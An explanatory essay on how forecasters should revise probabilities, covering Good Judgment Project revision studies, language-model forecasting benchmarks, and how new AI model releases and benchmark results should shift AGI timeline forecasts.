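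Forecasters' revision habits are also stable. The correlation between one half of the questions and the other was 0.98 for how often a person revised, 0.79 for the magnitude of the revisions and 0.75 for accuracy. An organisation can therefore learn how someone revises long before it learns whether she is right, which is useful when questions take years to resolve. Once past scores are available, they predict future accuracy better than the habits do. When Atanasov and colleagues added past accuracy to their model, the effect of magnitude fell by about three-quarters.

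Among forecasters who revised equally often and by similar amounts, those who more often confirmed an old forecast scored slightly worse. This finding is weaker than the other two. On its own, the confirmation rate had almost no correlation with accuracy, and the link faded after also accounting for scores on tests of intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness. Re-entering a number can't itself damage a score, because the scoring rule carried the old forecast forward anyway. At most, the habit identifies people who look at a question again and wrongly see no reason to change their forecast.

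The project named the top 2% of performers each season superforecasters and put them into teams the following year. Atanasov and colleagues analysed 175 of them separately. These superforecasters made 5.1 forecasts per question, and their average change was 11 points. Their changes were probably smaller than the main sample's partly because they made about four times as many. If total expected movement is the same, four times as many changes should each be about half as large.

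That can't be the whole explanation, since the frequency and size of revisions had a correlation of only −0.26 in the main sample. Many people revised often in large steps, or rarely in small ones. Among superforecasters, those who made smaller changes still scored better. Those who revised more often also scored better, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Going from one change per question to four may well improve accuracy more than going from four to seven.

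### Why shrinking the changes would not help

Atanasov and colleagues tested whether forecasters should make smaller changes by altering their participants' forecast histories. They kept every first forecast and multiplied all later changes by a fixed factor between 0.7 and 1.3. At a factor of 0.7, the forecaster who went from 25% to 45% to 9% would instead have gone from 25% to 39% to 14%. They then scored the last forecast on each question.

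Participants' changes to their forecasts were close to the best size, if anything a little too small. Shrinking the changes made scores up to 4% worse, while enlarging them by 20 to 30% made scores 0.3% better. People who already made small changes would also have gained slightly, by 0.7%, from larger ones. On their last forecasts, about 65% of participants would have done better with larger changes and 25% with smaller ones.

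Accurate forecasters made smaller changes, mainly because they had less to correct. The size of a person's changes predicted the accuracy of their first forecast almost three times as strongly as that of their last. People who revised often made first forecasts that were no more accurate than anyone else's, but their last forecasts were much more accurate. They also logged in more, clicked on more news links, knew more about politics and scored higher on open-mindedness. People who made small changes didn't read more news, but they did better on tests of abstract reasoning and numeracy.

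Revising often and revising by small amounts seem to reflect different abilities. A forecaster can act on the finding about frequency by returning to her questions and looking for news. The finding about magnitude is less useful in practice, except as a reason to take care over the first forecast. If she starts at 70% for an event with a base rate of 20%, she should still make the large revision she will need later.

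At the start of each season, the project also randomly assigned about half the participants to roughly an hour of training in finding base rates, combining conflicting sources, and revising forecasts in response to news. The training did not include advice to make small changes. Trained forecasters scored 8 to 10% better over each season. They changed their forecasts by an average of 19 points, compared with 22 for the others. They also revised about 15% more often, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.075).

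Atanasov and colleagues attribute 29% of the benefit of training to smaller changes and 17% to more frequent ones, but the ranges are wide (9% to 55% for size and −2% to 35% for frequency). The project randomly assigned forecasters to training, so it can show that training improved accuracy and made changes smaller. It didn't randomly assign anyone to make smaller changes, so it can't show that those changes improved accuracy. A forecaster who learns to start from a base rate will make a better first forecast, which improves her score and leaves her with less to correct. The smaller changes could therefore be a by-product of better first forecasts.

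Atanasov and colleagues also compared each person's total movement with the total that Bayes' rule implies, and found that forecasts moved too much on average. People who made large changes exceeded that total by the most, while people who made small changes were close to it. This seems to contradict the simulation, in which larger changes improved the forecasts.

An overconfident first forecast could produce both results. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance to each of a set of events, only 70% of them happen, and she never revises until the outcome is known. Her starting forecast implies a total movement of 0.09. The actual movement, counting the final step to 100% or zero, averages 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. By this measure she has moved far too much, even though she didn't overreact to any news, and on the questions she got wrong she would have done better to move sooner and further.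 Another possible explanation, suggested by the laboratory results, is that people overreact to weak news early in a question's life and underreact to strong news near the end. The simulation scored only last forecasts, so it would have detected the underreaction but not the overreaction. The published comparisons don't show which explanation is right, and both may be.

### When news arrives in large steps

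Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to fields where large shifts are far more common. Their examples are professional sport, where one event can change a game or a season, and drug trials, where data become public in a few very informative releases. They doubt that sudden political change would overturn the results, since the tournament included questions about the Arab Spring and the Greek financial crisis.

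The study's breakdown of its results gives some reason for caution. Most of the tournament questions asked whether something would happen by a deadline, and on 73% of all questions timing mattered and the status quo held. On such questions, a forecaster who gradually lowers her probability as the deadline approaches will make many small changes and score well. On the remaining questions, which include those where something did change, the link between small changes and accuracy was about a third as strong and too weak to distinguish from zero. Only 165 people had answered enough of these questions to be included, so the link may still exist.

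Limiting the size of a change makes forecasts less accurate when the news is decisive. Suppose a question depends on a single test of a new AI model. A forecaster is at 30% when the result comes out, and it should take her to 95%. She has read that good forecasters take small steps, so she moves ten points a week, from 40% in the first week to 90% in the sixth. Each week, her expected Brier penalty (on the scale from 0 to 1) exceeds what it would be at 95% by the square of the gap between her forecast and 95%. This excess averages 0.12 over the six weeks. She also always knows which way she will move next, which violates conservation of expected evidence.

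On some AI questions, evidence arrives steadily. Evidence about a trend in time horizons, for example, accumulates from one model to the next. On others, it arrives in occasional large pieces. A question about a law can go months without news, and whether any model will pass a certain test by December may depend on one release. Atanasov and colleagues advise looking for people who revise often in small steps, which seems sound for the first kind of question. On the second kind, a forecaster who changes nothing for months and then moves by 60 points may have done everything right.

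The record of AI forecasts so far gives the warning some support. Todd found that superforecasters, who earned their reputation on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated AI progress, and Lifland and colleagues' latest revision was large. Neither case shows whether people who habitually make small revisions do worse on AI questions than people who make large ones. Finding out would require following many forecasters through many AI questions, as the Good Judgment Project did for politics. The questions would also have to depend on more than one trend.

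### Language models that read one more headline

With a language model, unlike with a person, researchers can ask for a forecast without a piece of news, ask again with it, and be sure that memory of the first answer doesn't influence the second.

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, built EvolveCast, a benchmark that tests how well language models revise forecasts in response to news. They took yes-or-no questions from Metaculus with at least 100 forecasts each. To find when news had arrived, they looked for new comments from forecasters, searched for articles from the week before each comment, and kept the headline that best matched it. This gave them 1,613 question-headline pairs. They asked each model for a forecast as of the question's date, and then for another as of the headline's date with the headline included. They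 judged each revision against the change in the Metaculus community's forecast over the same period rather than the final outcome, because a forecaster who moves from 10% to 15% on good evidence has revised correctly even if the event never happens.

The models were small and open, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Half had extra training in step-by-step reasoning, and the other half were matching models without it. Yuan and colleagues classified every revision as up, down or unchanged, and counted how often the model's direction matched the community's. The best reasoning model matched 35% of the time and its counterpart 26%. For the 8-billion-parameter models, the figures were 34% and 22%.

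Choosing at random among three answers would match the community 33% of the time. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models often get the direction right but move their forecasts too little. The claim about direction is hard to reconcile with these figures. The models did better when asked directly whether the headline should move the forecast up, down or not at all, and the 8-billion-parameter model then agreed with the community 49% of the time. This suggests that part of the error comes from subtracting one rough probability from another.

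The models' answer format may account for some of it. They stated their probabilities on a scale from 1 to 10, so they couldn't report a change of three points, yet a community change of three points counted as a movement they should have matched. The size of the revisions is even harder to interpret. Before making the comparison, Yuan and colleagues put the community's probability through a formula that turns 90% into 70% and 100% into 73%. A model that agreed exactly with a community at 90% would therefore look 20 points too confident. The formula preserves the direction of each revision, because a higher probability still gives a higher number, but it changes the size.

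A more robust finding is that when models received all the headlines so far instead of only the latest one, agreement fell from 35% to 32% for one of the larger reasoning models and from 34% to 30% for the other. They increasingly reported movement when the community forecast had not changed. Giving the models the human forecast itself as background, as Yuan and colleagues also did, produced no measurable improvement.

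### A system that keeps a running forecast

Larger models do better, and researchers can also change how a model handles evidence as it accumulates. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system in which a language model searches the web for up to ten steps before submitting a forecast. At every step, the model must record its current probability, its confidence, the main evidence for and against, and any unanswered questions, then choose its next search. The system runs five times independently on each question and averages the forecasts.

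Murphy tested the system on 400 question-date pairs from ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting questions. Half the questions came from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and the other half asked whether a figure such as a share price would be higher on a later date. All the forecast dates were in late October or early November 2025. Murphy ran the tests after the outcomes were known, so the forecasts were reconstructed rather than live, and he had to stop the system from finding the answers. He filtered the searches by date and had a second model remove pages that contained later information. A third model checked the remaining results and flagged 1.5% as leaks.

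He reports results on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − the square root of the average Brier score). A perfect forecaster gets 100 and someone who always says 50% gets 50. The system scored 73.3 using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A simple rule with no language model, which used market prices where they existed and base rates elsewhere, scored 69.9. The improvement came mostly from the questions about figures. On the market questions, the system was given the market price and beat it by 2.3 points, which could be chance.

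To learn whether the running forecast helped, Murphy compared the system with a version that searched in the same way but didn't have to write down its beliefs. Writing them down raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 3.0 points and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash's by 2.0. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell by 0.4, about the limit of what chance would produce. Murphy doesn't know why. With a running forecast, each Gemini model's five runs on the same market question agreed much more closely, but GPT-5.4's didn't. The running forecast may therefore help by making a model's answers more consistent, and GPT-5.4's were perhaps consistent already.

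He also tested a version that discarded the old search results, so the model kept only its latest summary of beliefs and the newest piece of evidence. On the 92 questions where all runs finished, this version scored 2.4 points higher than the one with the full history, though the difference could again be chance. Together with the EvolveCast result on accumulated headlines, this suggests that some language models handle a summary of past evidence better than the full evidence.

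The revisions can be abrupt. In one run, the model forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, which it didn't. The model began at 50% and fell to 5% after its first search, reasoning that attempts to rename places usually fail. It rose to 65% when it learned of President Trump's executive order and Google's decision to change its maps. The forecast stayed there through seven more steps of searching, then dropped to 28% at the last step because the model concluded that WorldAtlas used fixed map images that would take years to replace.

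That last change of 37 points followed no new search result. The model already had the signs that the maps were fixed images, but connected them only when it had to submit. A person who rereads her notes before a deadline may do the same, and she would be wrong to leave her forecast unchanged just because nothing had happened that day. In the other four runs, the model didn't work out that the maps were fixed images, and the average forecast across all five runs was 57%. The event didn't happen, so a 57% forecast scores 0.32, which is worse than the 0.08 from the run that made the connection but better than the average of the five individual scores, about 0.36. An average forecast can never score worse than the average of the individual scores, because squaring penalises large errors more than proportionally.

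An earlier title of Murphy's paper described the method as sequential Bayesian updating. Murphy makes clear that the resemblance is loose, because the language model produces each new probability without calculating likelihoods or multiplying by them. For comparison, he built a version that follows Bayes' rule. For each batch of search results, a language model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the results would be if the answer were yes and, in a separate request, how typical they would be if it were no. He added 0.5 to each rating, divided the first by the second, and used the result as a likelihood ratio. For example, ratings of 8 and 3 give 8.5/3.5, or about 2.4.

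On 80 questions, the best version of this procedure scored 65.7, while the ordinary system scored 70.4 on the same evidence. Ignoring the evidence and keeping the starting forecast, which was the market price or 50% where there was none, would have scored 63.1. Following the formula therefore improved on the starting forecast by only about a third as much as the ordinary system did.

Even this needed correcting, so Murphy multiplied every log likelihood ratio by a constant. In the best version the constant was 0.35, which turns a ratio of 2.4 into one of about 1.4. When the model rated the raw search results without seeing what it had already found, the best constant was 0.05, so the evidence had almost no effect on the forecast. Successive searches often return the same facts, and without the constant the formula counts them repeatedly, like the reprinted wire story. The ratings were also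 poor substitutes for probabilities. Murphy had tried asking the model for the likelihood ratio directly, but it gave exaggerated values, often in the wrong direction.

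## How much should a new AI model change a forecast?

A new model should change a forecast only to the extent that its results differ from what each of the forecaster's hypotheses predicted for that date. AI companies release stronger models every few months, and most releases set a record on some test. If a forecaster thought a record by now was equally likely whether progress was fast or slow, it has a likelihood ratio of 1, and she shouldn't change her forecast because of the record alone, though its size may still be evidence.

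To learn from a new model's benchmark result, a forecaster has to know what she expected, which is hard to reconstruct honestly after seeing the result. She should therefore write down, before the release, the range of results that each hypothesis makes likely. When the result comes, she compares how probable each hypothesis made it. She then subtracts any evidence she has already counted from a leak, a preview, or another benchmark that usually moves with this one.

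### A model that measures 12 hours

In an invented example, the best time horizon so far is 5 hours, and the next model arrives six months later. The forecaster gives a 50% chance each to horizons doubling every 4 months and every 7 months. Six months is 1.5 doublings on the faster trend, which predicts about 14 hours, and 0.86 doublings on the slower one, which predicts about 9. The new model's measured horizon is 12 hours.

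That is 0.24 doublings below the first prediction and 0.41 above the second, so it favours the faster trend. How strongly depends on how far single models usually land from the trend. Companies time their releases differently and put different amounts of effort into software skills, and the test has errors of its own. If this scatter follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of s doublings, the likelihood ratio is

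exp[(0.41² − 0.24²) / 2s²]

| Spread s, in doublings | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the faster trend |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.09 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 1.24 | 55% |
| 0.3 | 1.83 | 65% |

With a spread of 0.8, about two-thirds of models on the faster trend would land between 8 and 25 hours, and about two-thirds on the slower trend between 5 and 16, so a result of 12 hours is unremarkable on either. A result of 11.3 hours would have more than doubled the record, but it would have left her at 50% whatever the spread, because it is exactly halfway between the two predictions on a logarithmic scale.

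Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, forecaster Peter Wildeford's forecasting model predicted a horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% range of 1.4 to 4.4 hours, or a spread of about half a doubling (*GPT-5*, 2025). METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes, with a range of 1 to 4.5 hours. With that much uncertainty, one AI model released six months into a forecast can't do much to distinguish a 4-month doubling time from a 7-month one. A later measurement distinguishes them better, because after 18 months the two trends in the example predict 113 hours and 30 hours, a gap much larger than half a doubling.

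Counting the same evidence twice can inflate even these small changes. If a trusted leak has already given the figure of 12 hours, an official announcement of it adds nothing. With a spread of 0.3, counting both would take the forecaster to 77% instead of 65%. Previews can create the same overlap. OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024, months before its public release. According to Wildeford, the demonstrated results were shocking and the release was underwhelming by comparison. A forecaster should have made most of her revision in December.

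Results on benchmarks that move together also shouldn't be counted as separate evidence. Before GPT-5 came out, one commenter calculated that, if past correlations held, a time horizon of 2.75 hours would correspond to a score of 78 to 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Someone who already knows the horizon is 2.75 hours learns almost nothing from a SWE-bench Verified score of 79%.

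### What Ryan Greenblatt expected of GPT-5

Shortly before GPT-5's release, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote down his expectations for it in *Should we update against seeing relatively fast AI progress in 2025* (2025). Around the time of the o3 announcement, he had seen reasons to expect unusually fast progress. AI companies had used little computing power for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts at problems, so they could increase it quickly. OpenAI perhaps hadn't tried hard to apply reinforcement learning to long software tasks. Larger initial training runs, some of which had gone wrong apparently by chance, might also begin to improve models.

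Several releases had already counted against this view. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 were somewhat weaker than it implied. OpenAI had released nothing substantially better at software than o3 in the seven months since announcing it. Greenblatt gave less weight to a disappointing model from xAI because xAI might have scaled up badly, which would be fairly likely regardless of how much scaling helps.

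For GPT-5 he started from o3's horizon of 1.5 hours and the 4-month trend. The two releases were four months apart, so the trend gave 3 hours. He rounded this down to 2.75, partly because of early reports about the model. He thought a large jump, to a horizon above 6 hours, was plausible but unlikely. He added that a result slightly below trend would be harder to recognise than one far above it, since tests can barely distinguish 2 hours from 3.

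GPT-5's measured 2 hours 17 minutes is 0.6 doublings above o3. A 7-month trend would have given 2 hours 14 minutes, so the result fitted the slower trend slightly better, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 if we assume a spread of half a doubling. With that spread, the result was about 36 times as probable if the expected value was 3 hours as if it was 6. GPT-5 was weak evidence for the slower of two ordinary trends and strong evidence against a leap. But strong evidence against something already thought unlikely can't change an overall forecast much. If Greenblatt had given the leap a 10% chance (an invented figure), the result would have cut that to 0.3% and moved less than ten points of probability to other outcomes.

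He published his revision after the release, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). At the start of the year, he had thought that models might plausibly reach an 8-hour horizon by that August. In fact horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer record. Progress was faster than before, but much slower than the 8-hour scenario required, and he thought that even the speed-up might be a single jump at o3's release. His forecasts concerned AI that could fully automate AI research and development:

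| Full automation arrives | View at the start of 2025 | View in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 25% | about 15% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | about 30% |
| Later or never | 50% | about 55% |

He gave totals for the start of 2029 and the start of 2033, and the middle row is the difference between them. Half of the ten percentage points that left the earliest period moved to the next four years, so the 2033 forecast, which fell from 50% to 45%, understates the revision.

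Greenblatt thought that automation before 2029 would first require models to complete month-long tasks at 80% reliability by about the start of 2028. Horizons would have to double every 96 days for that to happen, and he gave it roughly a 25% chance. After that, he expected AI to take substantially more than a year to automate research engineering, and perhaps another three to eighteen months to automate the rest. The 2033 forecast was less clear-cut. The trend had held up through 2025, which made him more confident in extrapolating it and would raise the probability, but he judged that the absence of very fast progress outweighed this.

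The eight months that had passed can explain only a little of the fall. At a constant hazard rate, they would have lowered a 25% chance over four years to 21%, but hardly anyone expected full automation during 2025, so their effect should have been smaller.

In the comments on the Redwood Research post, a reader asked whether Greenblatt was changing his forecast too much because of one model. OpenAI might have wanted a cheap product that matched its competitors, and might have been developing something stronger. If companies often do this, a modest release is nearly as probable when progress is fast as when it is slow, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Greenblatt replied that the update "isn't mostly from GPT-5", which had only prompted him to write up his changes for the year. He had worried before the release that he was still relying on old beliefs, so the revision was partly overdue.

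Wildeford kept his median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 2033 because GPT-5 was on trend. A reader objected that an on-trend result should narrow the forecast, leaving the average arrival date unchanged and pushing the median slightly later. The forecast should narrow, but whether the average or the median stays the same depends on the distribution. Suppose a forecaster gives equal chances to arrival in 4, 8 and 20 years, and an on-trend result raises the 8-year case to 60% and lowers the other two to 20% each. Her median stays at 8 years and her average falls from 10.7 to 9.6. The unchanged median does not show that her chance of arrival within five years has dropped from 33% to 20%, which is a large revision for anyone whose plans depend on the early dates.

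### The reversal after Claude Opus 4.5

Over 2025, the Metaculus median for strong AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026). Rob Wiblin, its podcast host, explained in January 2026 why people had become more sceptical. Training models to reason about mathematics and code hadn't made them good at booking a flight or organising an event. Much of the measured improvement also came from letting models think for longer, which was expensive to repeat. By February the article carried a note that opinion had swung back towards short timelines and was probably overshooting.

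Wiblin (2026) recounts in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 changed people's minds. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy had dismissed AI agents, which carry out long tasks without supervision, and thought they needed another decade. Two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind in his profession. Over December, tens of thousands of programmers reported that they could now hand whole projects to the model.

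Measured capability had not jumped in the same way. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from 40 benchmarks, had risen steadily since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Wiblin's explanation is that the chance of failing at any single step had fallen until it was quicker to delegate a well-specified task than to do it yourself. For example, on a task with 50 steps, a model that fails at 2% of steps and can't recover finishes 36% of the time. At 1% it finishes 61% of the time, and at 0.5%, 78%. If delegating is worthwhile only when the model finishes more than half the time, the model goes from useless to useful while its error rate falls smoothly. So in December, forecasts of the index needed little revision, but forecasts of how many programmers would use agents needed a lot.

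Wiblin compared the evidence from early 2026 with what he had predicted. METR's time horizons were doubling every four months, which was impressive, but he had expected it, so it didn't change his forecast. Useful agents had arrived about a year earlier than he might have guessed, AI companies' revenue had grown faster than almost anyone anticipated, and Anthropic was reporting that AI sped up its own research. He was unsure what to make of an original mathematical result from OpenAI. Models still failed at messy work, such as running a café, which suggested longer timelines. On balance, he shortened his timelines by about a year. In January he would have been shocked by fully automated AI research in 2027 and thought 2029 or 2030 plausible. By July he could imagine it happening in 2027 and thought 2028 plausible.

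Greenblatt also reversed course. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE means software engineering), he raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%. He had made most of the change in February. Opus 4.5 and an OpenAI model from about the same time were significantly better than he had expected, but he didn't think this was much of an update by itself, because some models are bound to be large jumps. Then Opus 4.6 exceeded his expectations again, even after he had taken Opus 4.5 into account. If he had instead compared both Opus models with his forecast from the previous summer, he would have counted the first surprise twice.

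He avoided another kind of double counting. More useful AI systems speed up AI research, so if they are further along than expected, progress from here should also be faster. But his earlier forecast already assumed that progress would speed up as automation approached, so he didn't count the news as additional evidence for a speed-up.

The measured trend alone doesn't explain the size of Greenblatt's revision. In the discussion under *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a commenter apparently addressing Greenblatt calculated that the latest doubling time would bring month-long tasks at 80% reliability only about six months sooner than in the GPT-5 post, while the median for full automation had moved by two years. The reply cited faster progress and more acceleration from AI itself. Greenblatt had also seen AI systems complete software projects that would take people months or years, which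 METR's tests didn't cover at the time. He called his numbers unstable, and in the last week of writing he had moved them moderately later just by thinking.

Going from 25% to 15% and then to nearly 30% within about a year adds up to only about 0.03 of movement, measured as the sum of squared changes, while a forecast that starts at 25% has an expected lifetime total of 0.19. The first revision corresponds to a combined likelihood ratio of about 1.9 against early automation, and the second to one of about 2.3 in favour. In another piece, which Wiblin lists among his sources, Greenblatt said in advance that he would make a much larger revision, radically shortening his timelines, if Anthropic's later model Mythos had really made the company's employees four times as productive.

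### One model with two scores

To compare a new model with a trend, a forecaster needs a score measured in the same way as the earlier ones. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions, reported two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The model scored 62.7% with one harness, the software that connects it to the game, and 99.9% with another.

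With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize ran both at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
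|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) explains that the comparison that spread after the launch set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Only Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, so the two scores weren't comparable. TNW, a technology news site, admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake. With the Standard harness for both models, the gain is 55 points instead of 92. That is still large, and a forecaster whose hypotheses had predicted scores of 20% and 40% should revise considerably. She shouldn't count the other 37 points as progress since Sol, because the comparison didn't include a test of Sol with the help Astra had.

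The higher score is also valid. It measures how well the model does with its maker's own tools, which may be the better guide to what customers can do with it. But a forecast question on whether any model will exceed 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year could resolve either way on these results unless its resolution criteria name the harness.

Before launching the benchmark, ARC Prize expected AI systems to need substantially more actions than people, even in games the systems solved. With the Provider Adapter, Astra instead used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt describing this as effectively human parity on the benchmark, though ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize had good reason to count the result as more than another record because it had expected the opposite.

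### The releases of November 2026

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November 2026, according to the dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reports that the first of these, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several evaluations. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had topped the index with 59, and Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) puts that ten points above Fable 5.1. If the settings were comparable, Fable gained 16 points in one version.

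The new version of Fable scored no higher than the old one on Arena, a site where people choose between two anonymous answers. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), ITHome's weekly summary of Arena's rankings, lists both at 1503, with margins of error of 9 points for the new version and 5 for the old. The ranking reflects users' preferences, and ordinary requests may no longer show which of two strong models is better.

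Other reactions were mixed too. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on a new benchmark of commercially valuable work but called it bad at software engineering. The paper described Google's Gemini 4 Neon as an impressive improvement that was still overrated, and Fable 5.2 as smart but expensive. These verdicts help customers choose a model, but a forecaster can't turn them into likelihood ratios without knowing what to expect in November if progress were fast and if it were slow.

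A forecaster who waits until after the release to choose her measure can use these models to justify almost any revision to her forecast. She would conclude that Fable had leapt ahead if she used the index, but that it had stalled if she used Arena. She therefore has to write down the test and settings beforehand, along with the range she expects. She also shouldn't count the three companies' flagships as three independent signs of fast progress, since they appeared within ten days and the companies use similar methods and chips.

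### Should a foreseeable shock move anyone?

Scott Alexander argues in *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) that people revise far too much after single events, however large. His main example is whether Covid came from a laboratory. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that laboratory leaks cause a pandemic in 33% of decades or in 10% of them. Her forecast for the next decade is about 21%. If Covid was a leak, her probability for the 33% rate rises to about 76% and her forecast to 27.5%. If it wasn't, her forecast falls to about 20%. A policy that makes sense at 27.5% probably made sense at 20%, so Covid's origin shouldn't matter much to the choice of policy.

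The same holds for a striking model release if the forecaster expected one every year or two. Alexander also warns about lessons that cancel each other out. After one scandal, members of his movement resolved to denounce a suspicious chief executive quickly, and after the next they resolved to wait for proof. The swings in opinion about AI in 2025 and 2026 look similar, and Wiblin, too, thought that opinion had changed more than the technology had.

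The update in Alexander's example is small because a leak is only 3.3 times as probable under one of his two theories as under the other. If the second theory had put leaks at 0.1% of decades instead of 10%, a confirmed leak would have almost ruled it out, and the forecast would have doubled from 17% to 33%. His advice therefore suits people who already had a reasonable distribution over future events. Someone who gave useful AI agents almost no chance before 2030 had to revise their forecast a great deal in December 2025. Alexander makes exceptions for events such as this, which someone thought nearly impossible, and for events that expose a flaw in the underlying model. He would also update on an improbable kind of event that happened twice in a row. Greenblatt treated Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in much the same way.

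Alexander also thinks dramatic events matter more for coordination than for belief. When everyone sees the same shock, people who already wanted a policy learn that others are ready to support it. So a startling release could justify a larger change in a forecast about legislation than in one about the technology.

Another objection is that likelihoods for unprecedented events are made up, since there are no past cases to count. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* treats this as a serious concern and sets two conditions for using Bayes' rule. The forecaster must understand each hypothesis well enough to work out what she would see if it were true, and she needs at least one hypothesis more specific than "I don't know".

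Many claims about AI fail the first condition. The claim that horizons double every four months implies a number for next spring, but the claim that AI will turn out badly does not imply any particular benchmark score. Until somebody works out how the two are connected, a new score gives no reason to revise that claim. The post's example of double counting is GPT-4. Someone surprised that companies could steer its behaviour with human feedback should have revised their forecast then, and changed it very little in response to later papers on other ways of steering it.

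Where the conditions hold, rough likelihoods can be enough. Suppose a forecaster gives fast progress a 20% chance and can say only that a release is between 1.5 and 3 times as probable if progress is fast as if it isn't. She should raise her forecast to somewhere between 27% and 43%. If she thinks the ratio could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.5, she doesn't know whether to raise or lower her forecast and has little reason to change it.

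### When no hypothesis predicted the result

Bayes' rule compares only the hypotheses on the forecaster's list, so it gives misleading answers when all of them are wrong. If the invented model measured 40 hours instead of 12, with a spread of 0.3 doublings, that result would be about 450,000 times as probable under the 4-month trend as under the 7-month trend. The rule would then raise her probability that horizons double every 4 months from 50% to near certainty. But even on that trend, the chance of a result so high is about one in 3.5 million, so the evidence also contradicts the hypothesis she would now be nearly certain of.

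One protection is to reserve some probability in advance for explanations she hasn't thought of. Say she reserves 2% and divides it equally among the doublings between 5 hours and 320. A result of 12 hours would reduce this share to under half a percent, because both trends predicted something close. A result of 40 hours would raise it to 99.9%. The exact range she chose hardly matters when the result is so far from what both trends predicted. If the share for unknown explanations becomes large, she should make her range for the next model much wider, but she can't infer anything more about what to expect.

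She then has to look for an explanation she hadn't considered. The measurement may be faulty, or models may scatter more than she assumed. With a spread of 0.8 doublings, the 4-month trend would produce a result this high about 3% of the time. If neither explanation is convincing, something about the new model may be different. Any explanation she invents after seeing the result will fit it, so the fit alone is poor evidence. She has to ask how probable she would have thought the explanation beforehand, and what it predicts that the others don't.

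Wiblin recounts that, on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, Claude had improved steadily for two years before Mythos delivered about six months of progress in three. Such a jump was unlikely if progress was still steady. The obvious alternative was that progress had permanently doubled in speed, which would have brought AGI much closer. But Mythos was also reportedly much larger than earlier Claude models, perhaps five times their size, so the jump could have been a one-off effect of training a bigger model early. Both explanations fitted the jump equally well but implied different rates of progress afterwards. Over the next two months, progress returned to roughly its old rate, which suggests that the model's size caused the jump. Wiblin cautions that two data points two months apart can't settle the matter. If he is right about the cause, forecasters should expect another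 such jump every year or two.

Greenblatt attributed part of his surprise in early 2026 to underestimating how well models do on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He had assumed that models' 50% horizon on these tasks would be about four times as long as on METR's tests. He now puts the factor at around 20 and thinks it could be well over 100. Easy checking helps because companies can train models on such tasks, and because a model can write its own tests and keep correcting its work until it passes them. He therefore predicts that by the end of 2026 the 50% horizon on these tasks will be years or decades, while the 90% horizon will still be closer to hours or days.

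## How much should a study or benchmark result change a forecast?

A study or benchmark should change a forecast less when the forecaster doubts that it measures what it is meant to measure. She can work out how much less by including that doubt in her likelihoods.

Take an invented study whose positive result has probability 0.8 if her claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 8, which would take her from 50% to 89%. But she thinks there is a 40% chance that the study doesn't measure what it claims, and in that case a positive result has probability 0.45 whether or not the claim is true. Her likelihoods are then:

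if the claim is true: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.66

if the claim is false: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.24

The ratio falls to 2.75, and she goes to 73% instead of 89%.

A larger sample wouldn't remove this doubt. Even if the study were so large that a sound method would always give a positive result when the claim was true and never when it was false, the same 40% doubt about the method would keep the ratio down to 0.78/0.18, or 4.3. Repeating the original study with the same method helps even less. If a flaw in the method would produce the same result again, two positive results together have a ratio of 3.0. Positive results from two studies with unrelated weaknesses would have a ratio of 2.75², or 7.6.

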